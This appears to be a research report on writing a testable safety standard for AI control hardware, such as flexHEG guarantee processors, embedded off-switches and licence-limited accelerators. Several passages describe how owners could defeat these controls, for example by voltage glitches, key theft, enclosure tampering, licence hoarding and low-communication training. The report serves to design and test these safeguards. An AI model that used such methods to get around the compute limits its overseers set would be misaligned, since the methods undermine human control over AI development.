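# Can a verifiable safety standard for AI control hardware be written, and what conformance testing would it need?

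## What is AI control hardware, and what does a standard do?

AI control hardware is equipment that enforces a limit on an AI system from outside the model. The limit might be a cap on computation, an expiring permission to operate, a restriction on which machines a chip can exchange data with, or a speed limit for a robot arm. Most recent interest is in the chips that train and run large AI models. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give the usual reason, which is that anyone can copy data and algorithms, but chips are physical objects and only a handful of companies make the advanced ones. A standard for AI control hardware would be a published set of requirements precise enough for a laboratory to test a device against them and report a pass or a fail.

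One example of AI control hardware is an accelerator, a chip built for the arithmetic of AI, that runs at full speed only while it holds a valid operating licence. Graphics processors (GPUs) in data centres are accelerators. The licence is a short digital file in which a regulator permits a set amount of work. A meter on the chip counts the work, and once the allowance is used up, the chip stops or slows down drastically until the operator loads a new licence. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes one such scheme, from the research institute RAND, in which the chip falls back to 1% of its normal performance. Intel On Demand is a commercial precedent, under which customers buy licences to unlock functions of a processor they already have.

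The company that buys this accelerator needs to know that it will keep running while the licence is valid. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a false alarm rate too low to matter on one chip can be a serious problem in a cluster of thousands. If each chip wrongly stopped once every ten years, about 27 chips in a cluster of 100,000 would stop each day. The buyer will also want to know what information leaves the chip, because the buyer's models are trade secrets.

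A regulator needs nearly the opposite assurance, that the chip does stop and that the meter counted correctly until then. This is hard to provide because the buyer keeps the chip in its own building for years. Most chip security protects the user from outsiders, as O'Gara and colleagues note, but here the user may be the attacker.

A rival government has more to worry about. Suppose two states agree to limit the training of large models, and companies in one of them design the chips. The other state has to worry about owners who tamper with the chips, and also about a designer who might include a hidden way to switch off its data centres, a channel that leaks its secrets, or an undisclosed exemption for chips that stay in the designer's country. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a design called flexHEG for agreements between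 states. They accept that it would have to be open source, open to audit and robust against tampering by governments, with a supply chain that every party can monitor to its own satisfaction. Even that may not be enough if one party can withhold licences. Ansari expects many states to find such a concentration of leverage unacceptable, however good the engineering.

### Two families of safety module

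A safety module here means a device separate from the AI model that monitors an AI system and enforces a stated limit on it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does not count, because the restraint is then part of the model. The module can still be part of the chip that runs the model. The design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) spreads thousands of small security blocks, each with fewer than 40,000 transistors, through the accelerator itself. Petrie and colleagues instead place a second, auditable chip, the guarantee processor, beside the accelerator in a sealed enclosure. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes a licence scheme that a software update could deliver without new parts, using protections that some accelerators already have. A standard would have to define where the module begins and ends in each case, or two laboratories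 could test different things under the same name.

Modules around accelerators limit computation by controlling how many operations a chip performs, which other chips it works with, or who must authorize its use. Modules around machines limit physical action. For example, a safety controller cuts power to a robot arm when a person steps into the arm's work area. The controller works the same way whether a conventional program or a neural network is steering the arm.

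The two families need different evidence. Speed, force and distance are closely tied to the injury that a machine module exists to prevent, and the usual threat is a fault, such as a worn relay or a broken wire. Engineers have a long-established discipline for this called functional safety, which covers the part of overall safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. An operation count is much less directly tied to any harm, and the threat may be a well-funded owner with a strong motive to get round the limit. One product can also combine both families. Petrie and colleagues consider fitting flexHEG chips to military drones so that a state could prove what constraints it had programmed into them, but they concede that it would be very hard to ensure nobody swapped out the chip once a conflict began.

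### The technical vocabulary

Nearly every proposal for accelerators uses the same few building blocks. *Firmware* is the low-level software stored in a device that starts it up and runs its basic functions. Anyone who can replace the firmware can usually remove a limit that it enforces, so the chip must be able to check that its firmware is genuine. A *digital signature* makes this possible. The signer signs a file with a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key, which anyone can use to check that the file came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered it since. Under *secure boot*, the chip checks the signature on its firmware at every start and does not run firmware that fails the check.

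Each check relies on the component that performs it. The chain of checks starts at the *root of trust*, a hardware component in which a flaw would undermine every later check. *Attestation* lets a remote party check the device too. The device signs a statement of its identity and the software it is running, and the remote party verifies the signature.

Nvidia's H100, a data-centre accelerator, already has secure boot, attestation and a root of trust based on keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, according to the RAND work that Ansari draws on. But an attestation shows only that a particular key signed a particular statement, not that the firmware is free of errors. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that if an owner extracts the private key from one chip, another device can sign in that chip's name.

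That is why physical protection matters. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish several grades of it, two of which recur in this report. *Tamper-evident* hardware lets an inspector notice interference quickly and cheaply, but does not prevent it. *Tamper-responsive* hardware (they write "tamper-respondent") detects interference and reacts, for instance by erasing its keys. They call hardware "tamper-proof" if no *relevant* attacker has the abilities and budget to tamper with it. A device can therefore be tamper-proof against a criminal gang but not against an intelligence service.

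Researchers disagree about which grade to require. Petrie and colleagues want a tamper-proof enclosure that wipes the keys when anyone opens it and can optionally destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses. Ansari thinks absolute tamper-proofing is the wrong goal and argues for tamper-evident assurance, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for signs of interference with nuclear material and equipment. Evidence of tampering is of little use unless someone inspects the hardware. A tamper response works without an inspector, but it can trigger by mistake and ruin an expensive chip, and many versions stop working when the power is off.

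### From requirement to certificate

Suppose a standard requires an accelerator to drop below 1% of its rated speed within ten seconds of using up its licence. A *conformance test* is a repeatable procedure for deciding whether a device meets a requirement. Here the tester loads a licence for 10¹⁸ operations, runs a workload with a known operation count, and times the drop. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100, would use up that licence in about 17 minutes, so a laboratory could repeat the test many times in a week on many samples.

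The laboratory's report records its test results. In the next step, *certification*, an independent body reviews the evidence and formally states that the product meets the standard. Readers may doubt the laboratory or the certifier, particularly when the manufacturer is paying both. To address that doubt, *accreditation* has a further body assess whether they are competent and impartial, and formally recognise them if they are. This body does not assess the accelerator itself.

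Certification covers only the requirements stated in the standard. For example, if the standard counts only floating-point operations, a chip can pass without metering its integer arithmetic, even though O'Gara and colleagues list integer units among the parts that perform fast matrix multiplication, the core operation of AI.

It also covers only the version that the laboratory tested. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install new firmware regularly, for example every three months, or else block the accelerator. On that schedule, the tested version would be out of date within three months unless the certification scheme had a way to handle updates.

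A standard also states the conditions of use it assumes, including temperature, supply voltage, who can touch the device and for how long. O'Gara and colleagues stress that existing security components, such as protected memory and tamper-resistant counters, were designed against other attackers and would need new testing before being used to restrain a chip's owner. A certificate issued for the original setting would only partly apply.

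### Working, resisting and making safer

There are three separate questions about a module: whether it works as specified, whether it resists an adversary, and whether the limit it enforces makes the AI system safer. It is easy to present evidence on one as if it answered another.

The H100's performance counters track arithmetic operations, memory accesses and power consumption, among other things. A laboratory could check their accuracy against known workloads, but even accurate counters are of little use to a regulator if the owner can rewrite them. Ansari judges them the weakest basis for metering against a hostile owner, because their designers intended them for debugging and firmware can reach them.

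Resistance also has to be defined against a particular kind of attacker. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a scale with three levels. At the lowest, attackers spend little and badly want to avoid discovery. At the middle level, they spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. At the highest, they spend very large sums and do not care who knows. Tamper evidence may deter the first two groups but does almost nothing against the third. Testing resistance also produces a different kind of evidence from testing function. A functional test can cover a known range of inputs, but an attacker can use a method that nobody had thought of at the time of the test. Researchers repeatedly found new ways into Intel's SGX, a feature that isolates sensitive code inside a processor, with attacks such as Foreshadow and Plundervolt. A laboratory can report at most that particular people, with a particular budget and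 amount of time, failed to break in.

A cap on training computation might do little for safety even if the computation were counted perfectly and nobody could break the cap. Drawing on work by Pistillo and Villalobos, Ansari lists four ways around such caps: a developer can fine-tune an existing model with a small amount of further training, transfer abilities from a larger model to a smaller one, enlarge a model after its initial training, or move the heavy computation from training to use. A fixed threshold also becomes outdated. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but on Ansari's figures, the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months.

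There is still a case for caps on computation. More computation has reliably produced more capable models, and a limit that delays evaders and raises their costs may be worth having even if some get around it. But bench testing cannot show how much a given limit improves safety, because that depends on what AI systems can do at a given scale, which keeps changing. *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a report from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, includes a presentation of flexHEG by the organisation Atlas Computing. Atlas acknowledged that it is not yet clear which rules such hardware should enforce, so it proposed rules that can be updated.

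### What exists now

The nearest published document on AI control in general is ISO/IEC TS 8200, *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024), a technical specification from the two main international standards bodies for technology. It covers how a person or another external agent can observe an AI system, intervene, and take over or hand back control. Some of its vocabulary would suit a safety module well. A *control point* is a part of the system's interface where someone can apply a control, and it can be a physical switch. A *safe state* is one that neither has nor leads to unwanted consequences or loss of control. The specification also has clauses on functional and non-functional testing, with sample documentation for the results. But ISO/IEC describe it as primarily guidance for design and use, and none of its headings deals with a separate hardware device,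 tampering, or an owner who wants the control to fail. Functional safety has its own general standards, and a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, discusses how they apply to AI.

No published standard or public draft for safety modules around accelerators seems to have appeared by early December 2026. This absence is hard to prove, but related work is consistent with it. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2024), urged the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to develop standards for AI hardware security with industry and the international bodies. Almost two years later, NIST's *Workshop Report on Rolling Next-Generation Secure Hardware into Standards* (2026) still listed unified standards, including guidance for AI hardware, among the priorities for future work. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a NIST draft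 from July, analyses threats and security gaps in AI data centres, which is useful background for a module standard but does not provide one. An IEEE project that began in 2023 defines test methods for an AI chip, but they cover its functions and performance in computer vision, not limits on its use.

One explanation is that there is little to standardise yet. Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms for readiness and classed on-chip metering, hardware-enforced licensing and embedded off-switches as "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Standards writers usually prefer to codify existing practice. Waiting has a drawback, though, because factories produce more chips without any such module each year.

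Legislation may arrive first. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the Chip Security Act, a US bill against chip smuggling, had been cleared to join the annual defence bill, which was not yet law. The act concerns where chips are, not how much they compute. The version that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster recalled Nvidia's representatives saying in private that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).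 The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) counts both location signals and periodic audits or inventories at the customer's site as mechanisms. The March text keeps the audit option, so the department could accept a regular stock check with no new device on the chip.

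## How would the hardware enforce a limit?

To limit an accelerator, a safety module needs information about what the accelerator is doing and a way to stop it, and the owner must not be able to block either. FlexHEG, embedded off-switches, and licence schemes that reuse existing parts meet these needs in different ways.

### The guarantee processor and the interlock

Petrie and Aarne (2025) describe flexHEG in the most detail in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. The guarantee processor, a small computer that applies the rules, needs a reliable clock, a source of random numbers, and enough speed to recompute a sample of the accelerator's results. They suggest roughly the computing power of one of the 192 identical units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, about half a per cent of the chip's total. A processor this simple is easier to audit. Its maker can publish the design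 without revealing how the accelerator works, and outsiders can compare the design with scans of chips picked at random. Governments that distrust every supplier could fit three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on the majority's output, although each extra supplier gives someone another chance to build in a means of sabotage.

The guarantee processor also needs measurements that the owner cannot fake. A card in a spare slot could read the accelerator's memory over PCIe, the usual connection between a computer and its add-on cards, but those readings pass through several components, and a capable owner might falsify them. An interlock avoids this problem for traffic because it sits on the only path for data and instructions into and out of the accelerator. The guarantee processor can read the interlock's buffer, so together they can inspect, encrypt or block traffic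 without relying on the accelerator to report it. Computation inside the accelerator is harder to verify from outside, so a verified operation count needs further evidence.

An interlock closer to the accelerator's core can monitor more activity, but it must also handle data at a higher rate. According to the figures Petrie and Aarne use, an H100 exchanges about 3,000 gigabytes a second with its memory, 900 over NVLink (Nvidia's fast connection between accelerators) and 128 over PCIe, which leads to the wider network. They prefer to place the interlock at the slow end, in the network interface controller (the component that connects a server to the data-centre network), because operators can already swap it for another maker's. Amazon does so in its version of the NVL72, an Nvidia rack of 72 Blackwell accelerators.

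Inside an NVL72, the accelerators exchange data over NVLink through separate switches, and that traffic never reaches the network controller. A controller can therefore act as the interlock for a whole rack but not for one accelerator, and only if the secure enclosure surrounds the rack. The rack also has a front-end network for storage and internet access, and another network for management. A laboratory that tested only the modified controller could pass it even if data moved freely through either of these networks.

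### Encrypted cluster formation

An accelerator helping to train a large model, observed alone, appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. But the training takes thousands of accelerators that constantly exchange results, so restricting which ones can exchange data limits the size of a training run. flexHEG enforces this restriction with encryption.

An operator who wants to link 1,000 accelerators first submits a map that lists every device and the devices it will send data to. Each accelerator's guarantee processor finds its recipients on the map and looks up their public keys. It can get the keys from a table stored on the device or from an external governance service, which may refuse the connection or limit its bandwidth or duration. The guarantee processor then generates a random session key and uses it to encrypt everything its accelerator sends. It gives each approved recipient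 a copy of the session key, encrypted with that recipient's public key. The recipient's guarantee processor decrypts the copy, can check that the sender is also approved, and loads the key into its decryption hardware. Devices outside the group cannot read the data, so if the service approves no more than 1,000 devices, the cluster cannot grow beyond that number.

O'Gara and colleagues describe two forms such a cap could take. A *fixed set* joins particular chips into a pod with very little bandwidth to anything outside it. An *adjustable cap* lets each chip communicate with a certain number of others, which only an authorised party can change. The fixed set is simpler, but chips in large clusters fail regularly, and how to admit a replacement securely is still an open question.

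Both forms can fail after a few break-ins. To save work, each flexHEG sender uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks one device can read and forge the traffic of every sender whose key it holds. O'Gara and colleagues describe a more general problem: several clusters can train copies of one model and exchange only averaged updates, which a few compromised devices could carry between clusters that are supposed to be separate. By contrast, an owner who wants to defeat a licence has to break every chip. Training methods that need little communication weaken the cap further. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds, and rates chip-level networking limits as "speculative", the lowest of four grades.

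### The secure enclosure and the disabling mechanisms

None of this works if the owner can open the machine and rewire it. A tamper-responsive enclosure has a conducting track running back and forth through its walls, and a circuit measures the track's resistance or capacitance, which changes if someone drills or cuts into it. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation, voltage disturbances and sudden temperature changes, and a battery keeps them running when someone unplugs the machine.

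A *physically unclonable function* can do part of this job without a battery. It derives a secret key from tiny irregularities in a physical object, here the enclosure wall, so damage to the wall destroys the key. But regenerating the key may take seconds, while active sensors respond in milliseconds. Losing the key also won't disable the accelerator unless the accelerator needs something that the key decrypts, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that an attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once, perhaps from a disloyal employee, to make every opened device work again.

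How drastic the response should be depends on the rule. If the owner has only promised to report past use, it may be enough to erase the key that signs the reports and alert an inspector. If the rule restricts future use, the response has to disable the accelerator before the attacker can remove the module. Petrie and Aarne list several ways:

- Capacitors can discharge into the chip and burn out its circuits. An installer could add them to existing accelerators.
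- *Antifuses*, tiny connections that start open and close permanently under high voltage, can corrupt the chip's logic in thousands of places. The chip's designer has to include them from the start.
- A reactive material on the chip's surface can destroy it with heat. This option is still experimental.

*Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) reported physical tests of another destructive mechanism, which ruined the GPU in some arrangements and left it intact in others.

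A foreign buyer may worry that the designer could trigger the tamper response from abroad. To prevent this, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response fully separate from the guarantee processor, so that no remote command can reach it. This protects the hardware, but the owner could still lose access to it, because a guarantee processor that receives no licence or update can block the accelerator.

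Petrie and Aarne expect that states can probably get through the best enclosures available today, but they could not estimate the cost per device. That cost matters a great deal because an attack that takes a specialist a week is practical for stealing one model but not for unlocking 100,000 accelerators.

### Distributed off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* relies much less on an enclosure. Each of its security blocks holds a counter, the usage allowance, which is zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random 128-bit number to be used once, called a nonce. The owner passes the nonce to the authoriser, who signs a licence for that nonce alone. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into its circuits and, if the signature is valid, raises the allowance by a set amount. The next nonce will be different, so an old licence cannot be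 reused. Each operation lowers the allowance by one. When the allowance is zero, the block shuts off a small piece of ordinary logic that only it controls, such as an adder or a switch that routes data.

The blocks take up little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate. The rest of the block brings the total to about 40,000. Ten thousand blocks need 400 million transistors, which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. The design work may be a bigger burden, since engineers have to fit the blocks among fast circuits without slowing those circuits down.

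Redundancy is the main defence. Attackers have to defeat most of the blocks on every chip without damaging the logic next to them, whereas usually one flaw is enough. Suppose a *voltage glitch*, a brief disturbance of the power supply timed to make a circuit skip a check, works on any given block 99% of the time. If the blocks failed independently, the chance of defeating 1,000 at once would be about one in 23,000. But identical blocks on a shared power supply would not fail independently, so the design varies the timing of the checks from block to block.

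Some attacks bypass every block or defeat all of them at once, and testing a single block would reveal little about a chip's vulnerability to them. A thief with the authoriser's private key can sign unlimited licences. A logical error in the block's design is present in every copy, and an owner might find a route through the chip that no block controls. The paper's proposed defences include separate keys for different batches, several different block designs on each chip, and an audit of the chip's layout.

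The design also creates practical problems for a data centre. The paper suggests licences that last for days, so that chips can keep working through a network outage. But a chip that loses power loses its allowance and generates new nonces, so it cannot restart until the authoriser replies. A power cut during a network outage would therefore leave the whole site idle. Security staff may also object to sending random-looking data out of an isolated site. The paper estimates about 10 kilobytes per chip, which is roughly right for a chip with 1,000 blocks, but a chip with 10,000 blocks would send 160 kilobytes.

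The blocks count operations but don't detect what the operations are for, so they can enforce a total allowance for a chip but not a rule that treats training differently from ordinary use. The paper leaves licences for particular models or workloads to future work.

### Existing counters and offline licensing

RAND's offline licensing scheme reduces an unlicensed chip to 1% of its performance. It could use the H100's performance counters to measure use. According to Ansari, added logic would compare a counter with a maximum set by the licence. The owner can deliver the licence by any route, including by hand, so the chip needs no internet connection.

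A limit enforced through firmware alone needs secure boot and *rollback protection*, which prevents the owner from reinstalling older firmware that lacks the limit. It also needs protected memory that keeps the record of used licences when the power is off. The weak point is the signature check at start-up, because a well-timed voltage glitch can make a chip without defences accept a false signature. Designers can repeat the check to catch such errors, but the attacker still has far fewer circuits to defeat than in the distributed design.

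A large cluster can still do a lot of computation at 1% of normal performance. If a licensed H100 performs 10¹⁵ operations a second, 100,000 unlicensed chips running at 1% of that speed would together perform 10¹⁸. They could pass the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 116 days if they ran continuously and could still exchange data at a useful speed. Few owners would want to waste 99% of such an expensive cluster, but a state that had lost access to licences might. The right fallback speed therefore depends on how many chips one owner could gather.

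Licences measured in operations also allow hoarding. An owner could leave chips idle and use the saved allowance for one large run. Petrie and Aarne raise this problem for licences that count clock cycles, and suggest usage reports as a remedy. An expiry date would also help, but only if the chip has a clock that the owner cannot slow down.

### Integrated, retrofitted, firmware and software versions

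A chip designer can build the enforcement module into the accelerator, or someone else can add it later. It can also be new firmware, or software on the computer that manages the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne compare these four versions, and which one is used matters more to a verifier than the choice of rule.

| Version | What it can measure | What it can stop | What a verifier has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
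| Integrated hardware | Potentially all traffic and much of the accelerator's internal state | Any operation, and it can disable the chip permanently | The accelerator's designer and factory, unless outsiders can audit the module's part of the chip |
| Retrofitted hardware | Power use, traffic through the part it replaces, and memory readings that an owner might falsify | Traffic through that part, or the whole accelerator if the enclosure can destroy it | The installer, the supply chain after the factory, and the enclosure that keeps module and accelerator together |
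| Firmware | Whatever the chip's own management processors can reach | The whole chip, when a licence runs out | The manufacturer's signing key, a closed design, and the signature check at start-up |
| Software | A signed record of the programs and data that the owner loaded | Nothing, because the owner can run other software | The processor makers' keys and the isolation of the protected environment |

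The software version runs in a *trusted execution environment*, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a record of the code loaded into it. An auditor can check this record, but a developer can run a forbidden job outside the environment and keep no record. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the software version with firmware. The regulator would issue the next licence only after receiving evidence that the accelerator's recent use complied with the rules, so an owner who ran unrecorded jobs would soon have no valid licence.

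Integrated hardware also has an advantage in the supply chain. If the guarantee processor is on the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, nobody can divert a batch of accelerators without it. A retrofitted module is added later, so somebody has to account for every unmodified accelerator until then. However, an outside firm can build a retrofit with far less help from Nvidia and adapt it for accelerators already in use.

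### The cost of encryption

An interlock that encrypts everything might slow the accelerator down or take up valuable space. Petrie and Aarne make a rough estimate for the H100. The standard cipher they assume, AES with a 256-bit key, puts the data through 14 rounds of about four operations each, or roughly 50 operations per byte. Authentication, which reveals any change made on the way, adds about half as much again, for a total of 75. Encrypting all NVLink traffic would then take this share of the chip's 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

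(900 × 10⁹ bytes per second × 75 operations per byte) ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) ≈ 3%

The same calculation gives about 11% for all memory traffic, at 3,000 gigabytes a second, and about 0.5% for PCIe, at 128 gigabytes a second. (The paper's PCIe line mistakenly shows the memory bandwidth, but the 0.5% result is correct for 128.) Protecting a rack's connection to the outside therefore adds little overhead, but encrypting every exchange between a chip and its memory adds a lot.

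These percentages are only a guide to scale. The 1.98 × 10¹⁵ figure is the chip's rate for 8-bit integer arithmetic, and the circuits that reach it are built for matrix multiplication, not encryption. A real device would use dedicated encryption circuits, which can do most of the work before the data arrives and so add almost no delay. The estimate also leaves out the time the guarantee processor takes to inspect traffic. Ansari notes that the published literature has not yet addressed how much performance a chip would lose if all its traffic passed through such a processor.

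Commercial demand may pay for much of the encryption hardware. The H100 has dedicated encryption circuits only for PCIe, as O'Gara and colleagues note. Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection among its 72 GPUs, including NVLink, according to VentureBeat. But Nvidia sells this feature to protect the customer's data from outsiders. A safety module would need the same circuits, but a guarantee processor would have to control which devices receive keys.

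Physical protection is less developed. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for defending AI systems against very capable attackers, notes that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. It also notes that memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell depend on a protected environment outside the accelerator, in the main processor of the host computer, which belongs to the owner.

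### Cooling and repair

A Blackwell accelerator can give off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater, and the 72 in a rack can give off 86 kilowatts. The enclosure, which is supposed to let nothing in, has to release all of this heat.

If the enclosure's wall runs between the chip and its cooling plate, the wall must be very thin and conduct heat very well, which leaves little room for sensors. If the enclosure also surrounds the cooling plate, air or liquid has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne suggest drawing air through a metal foam that has no straight path for a probe, and using radio waves to detect changes in the foam's shape. For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside. Secure enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades, but designers would have to adapt them to the shape and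 heat of AI accelerators.

Repair is at least as difficult. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, or more than eight a day. It attributed 78% of the unexpected ones to confirmed hardware issues. Many such faults can be fixed without opening a machine, but some require it. This conflicts with security, because nobody should be able to open an enclosure and close it again when a technician replacing a part does much the same things as an attacker removing the module.

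Large enclosures are quicker to design but make this conflict worse. If each accelerator had a 5% chance of needing replacement in a given year, an enclosure around one accelerator would have a 5% chance of needing to be opened, but an enclosure around 72 would have a chance of more than 97%. An attacker who got into the larger enclosure would also reach all 72 accelerators, and a false alarm could destroy them all. Small enclosures avoid these problems, but they must fit each model of accelerator more closely and need a new cooling design for each one.

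Petrie and Aarne suggest sealing spare accelerators into the rack so that it can keep working after several failures. This suits an NVL72, where every accelerator connects through central switches, but it suits Google's accelerators less well, because they pass data to their neighbours in a grid and a failed one leaves a gap in the route. If 5% failed each year, a rack would lose about 18 of its 72 accelerators over five years, and enough spares to replace them would add many times the 1–2% in cost that Petrie and Aarne think the market would normally tolerate. Tamper-evident seals make repairs easier, since a technician can break one in front of an inspector and fit another.

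### How ready the designs are

Ansari grades flexHEG as "requires R&D", the same as on-chip metering and embedded off-switches. This grade corresponds to the second and third steps of the nine-step scale that engineers use for technological readiness. A rule that several governments must approve a training run before it starts gets a lower grade, "speculative". Licensing that builds on the attestation already in commercial chips is graded "near-term", or "requires R&D" if it has to withstand a hostile owner. Ansari recommends adapting existing counters for domestic regulation, where cloud companies cooperate, and developing enclosed guarantee processors for agreements between states.

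Prototypes exist for parts of these designs. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) reported an effort to build a flexHEG demonstration from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. The effort was a starting point for other researchers and did not aim to meet all the security requirements. As of early December 2026, no one seems to have publicly shown a complete flexHEG device on a data-centre accelerator.

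The most thorough test of a single function is *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026), from November, which built a gate on the only control path between a processor and a small accelerator that multiplies matrices. Normally, software starts a job by writing a dozen values, one at a time, into the accelerator's registers, and the accelerator runs whatever they contain. With WADJET, a separate board first approves the job, encrypts the complete list of values and adds a sequence number. The gate holds the list while it verifies all of it, checks that the sequence number is newer than any it has accepted, and marks the approval as used. It then writes the values to the registers itself.

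In a test with a language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones. El-Hadedy also proved that the release logic works as specified for every possible input, which trial runs could not establish. Checking whole jobs mattered because, in a software model, a gate that checked each value separately released jobs that mixed parts of two approved ones. The gate delayed each job by about ten microseconds, which adds up to roughly two milliseconds over the 210 jobs in one pass through the language model.

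This is good evidence that a gate can reliably block unapproved work when the attacker controls only the software. WADJET leaves out physical attacks and assumes that someone trustworthy controls the gate's key, reset and configuration, so it doesn't show whether a gate would stop an owner who can tamper with the hardware. A reset erases the gate's memory of past jobs, so an owner who could reset it and load a new key could approve anything. The evidence also comes from a small embedded board, which is very different from a data-centre accelerator, and the approving board would have to handle every job on every chip.

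Petrie and Aarne estimate that, once a design is finished, integrated hardware would need 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips in frontier AI development. They allow one to four years for designers to add the module to all leading accelerators, a rough guess because Nvidia does not publish its design schedules. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years, based on Epoch AI's data on Nvidia chips, for the previous generation to stop being useful at the frontier. This second range assumes that the total stock of computing power keeps growing at its recent pace, about 2.3 times a year. At that rate, the chips in use at launch would make up about a tenth of the total after 2.7 years and a twenty-sixth after 3.9. If growth slowed, the old chips would remain useful at the frontier for longer.

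The timeline starts only when a manufacturer begins active work. A manufacturer that began in December 2026 would reach that point between the middle of 2030 and late 2034. Ansari cites a similar estimate by Aarne and colleagues of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for deployment. Older chips would keep working without a module, so a limit set well below the frontier would take even longer to become effective.

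Retrofits could arrive sooner. Petrie and Aarne thought in April 2025 that an outside project costing $10 million to $100 million could have one ready to deploy in two to four years, if the new parts proved easy to fit. Their plan relied on a tamper-evident enclosure and a modified network controller, so the first modules to reach a test laboratory may well record tampering but be unable to prevent it.

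## Which requirements can be written so that a device passes or fails?

A laboratory that received a safety module today would have no standard to test it against, but two published lists closely resemble drafts of one. Petrie and Aarne set out 25 design goals for flexHEG, from accurate timekeeping to the absence of deliberate security flaws. Two months earlier, Dalrymple (2025), who came up with the flexHEG idea, defined it with a shorter list of criteria in *flexHEG*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI.

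Under Dalrymple's criteria, the device must not let any authority watch the owner covertly, whatever firmware anyone installs later. It must work even if no data can leave the site. A governing authority must be able to stop certain computations, even if the owner has secret help from a foreign government, and breaking the device open must make it useless. The device may not stop the owner's work except under a published policy. Authorities must be able to change the policies about every ten minutes, and to permanently give up the power to make certain rules.

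Some of these requirements are ready for laboratory testing, while others are far from ready. The table shows one reasonable way to sort them. It leaves out two flexHEG goals, readiness by 2027 and integration at short notice, because they describe the project rather than the device.

| | FlexHEG design goals | Dalrymple's criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Testable as written | Runs general-purpose logic; reads workload data; can control the accelerator; checks rules automatically; fits standard racks and connections | Works with no outgoing data |
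| Testable once the standard adds a number or names an adversary | Timekeeping; resistance to attacks with and without physical intrusion; protected communication and storage; secure updates; verifiability by outsiders; cost; power; cooling; network speed; false positives; reliability; effort of showing compliance; effect on developers' work; range of accelerators | Limits that hold against the owner; fast policy updates; low cost in large clusters |
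| No test can settle | No backdoors; no intentional security flaws | No covert surveillance under any future firmware; no stopping except under disclosed policies; irreversible limits on future policies |

### What each group needs

The requirement that a device work without sending data out, for example, needs no further drafting. A laboratory connects the device through a *data diode*, a link that physically carries data in only one direction, and checks that every core function still works. The main design in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* would fail, because each security block has to send out a new random number before anyone can license it. The basic scheme in Petrie's (2024) *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* would pass. Each licence names one chip and carries a serial number, and the chip accepts only a number higher than any it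 has used before, so the regulator can issue licences without receiving data from it. But Petrie also suggests that regulators prevent hoarding by asking for signed proof that an owner has used up old licences, and that proof would have to leave the site.

Most of the flexHEG goals contain a word such as "minimal" or "infrequent" that needs a number before a device can pass or fail. For cost, Petrie and Aarne give a rough limit of 1–2% in ordinary conditions, rising to 5% if regulation requires the module and 20% if there is strong political support. A module that added 4% to the cost of a data centre would therefore fail in ordinary conditions but pass in the other two cases.

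Testing against a numerical limit can also be expensive. Suppose a standard allowed each device one wrongful halt per 100 years. To show with 95% confidence that a device meets this limit, a laboratory would need about 300 device-years without a wrongful halt, for instance from running 1,000 devices for 16 weeks. Few laboratories could borrow 1,000 data-centre accelerators for that long, so the evidence would probably have to come from early customers.

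A requirement for resistance to attack must specify an adversary as well as a number. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* mainly considers a covert project with about $1 billion, and aims to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more. For this adversary, a standard needs one minimum cost for developing an attack and another for repeating it on each chip. A single minimum of $100,000 a chip, the budget divided by the number of chips, would be misleading, because an attacker who spent $900 million on finding a method would have only $10,000 a chip left to apply it. Security certification already records such decisions in a protection profile, which states the threats and security requirements for one class of product.

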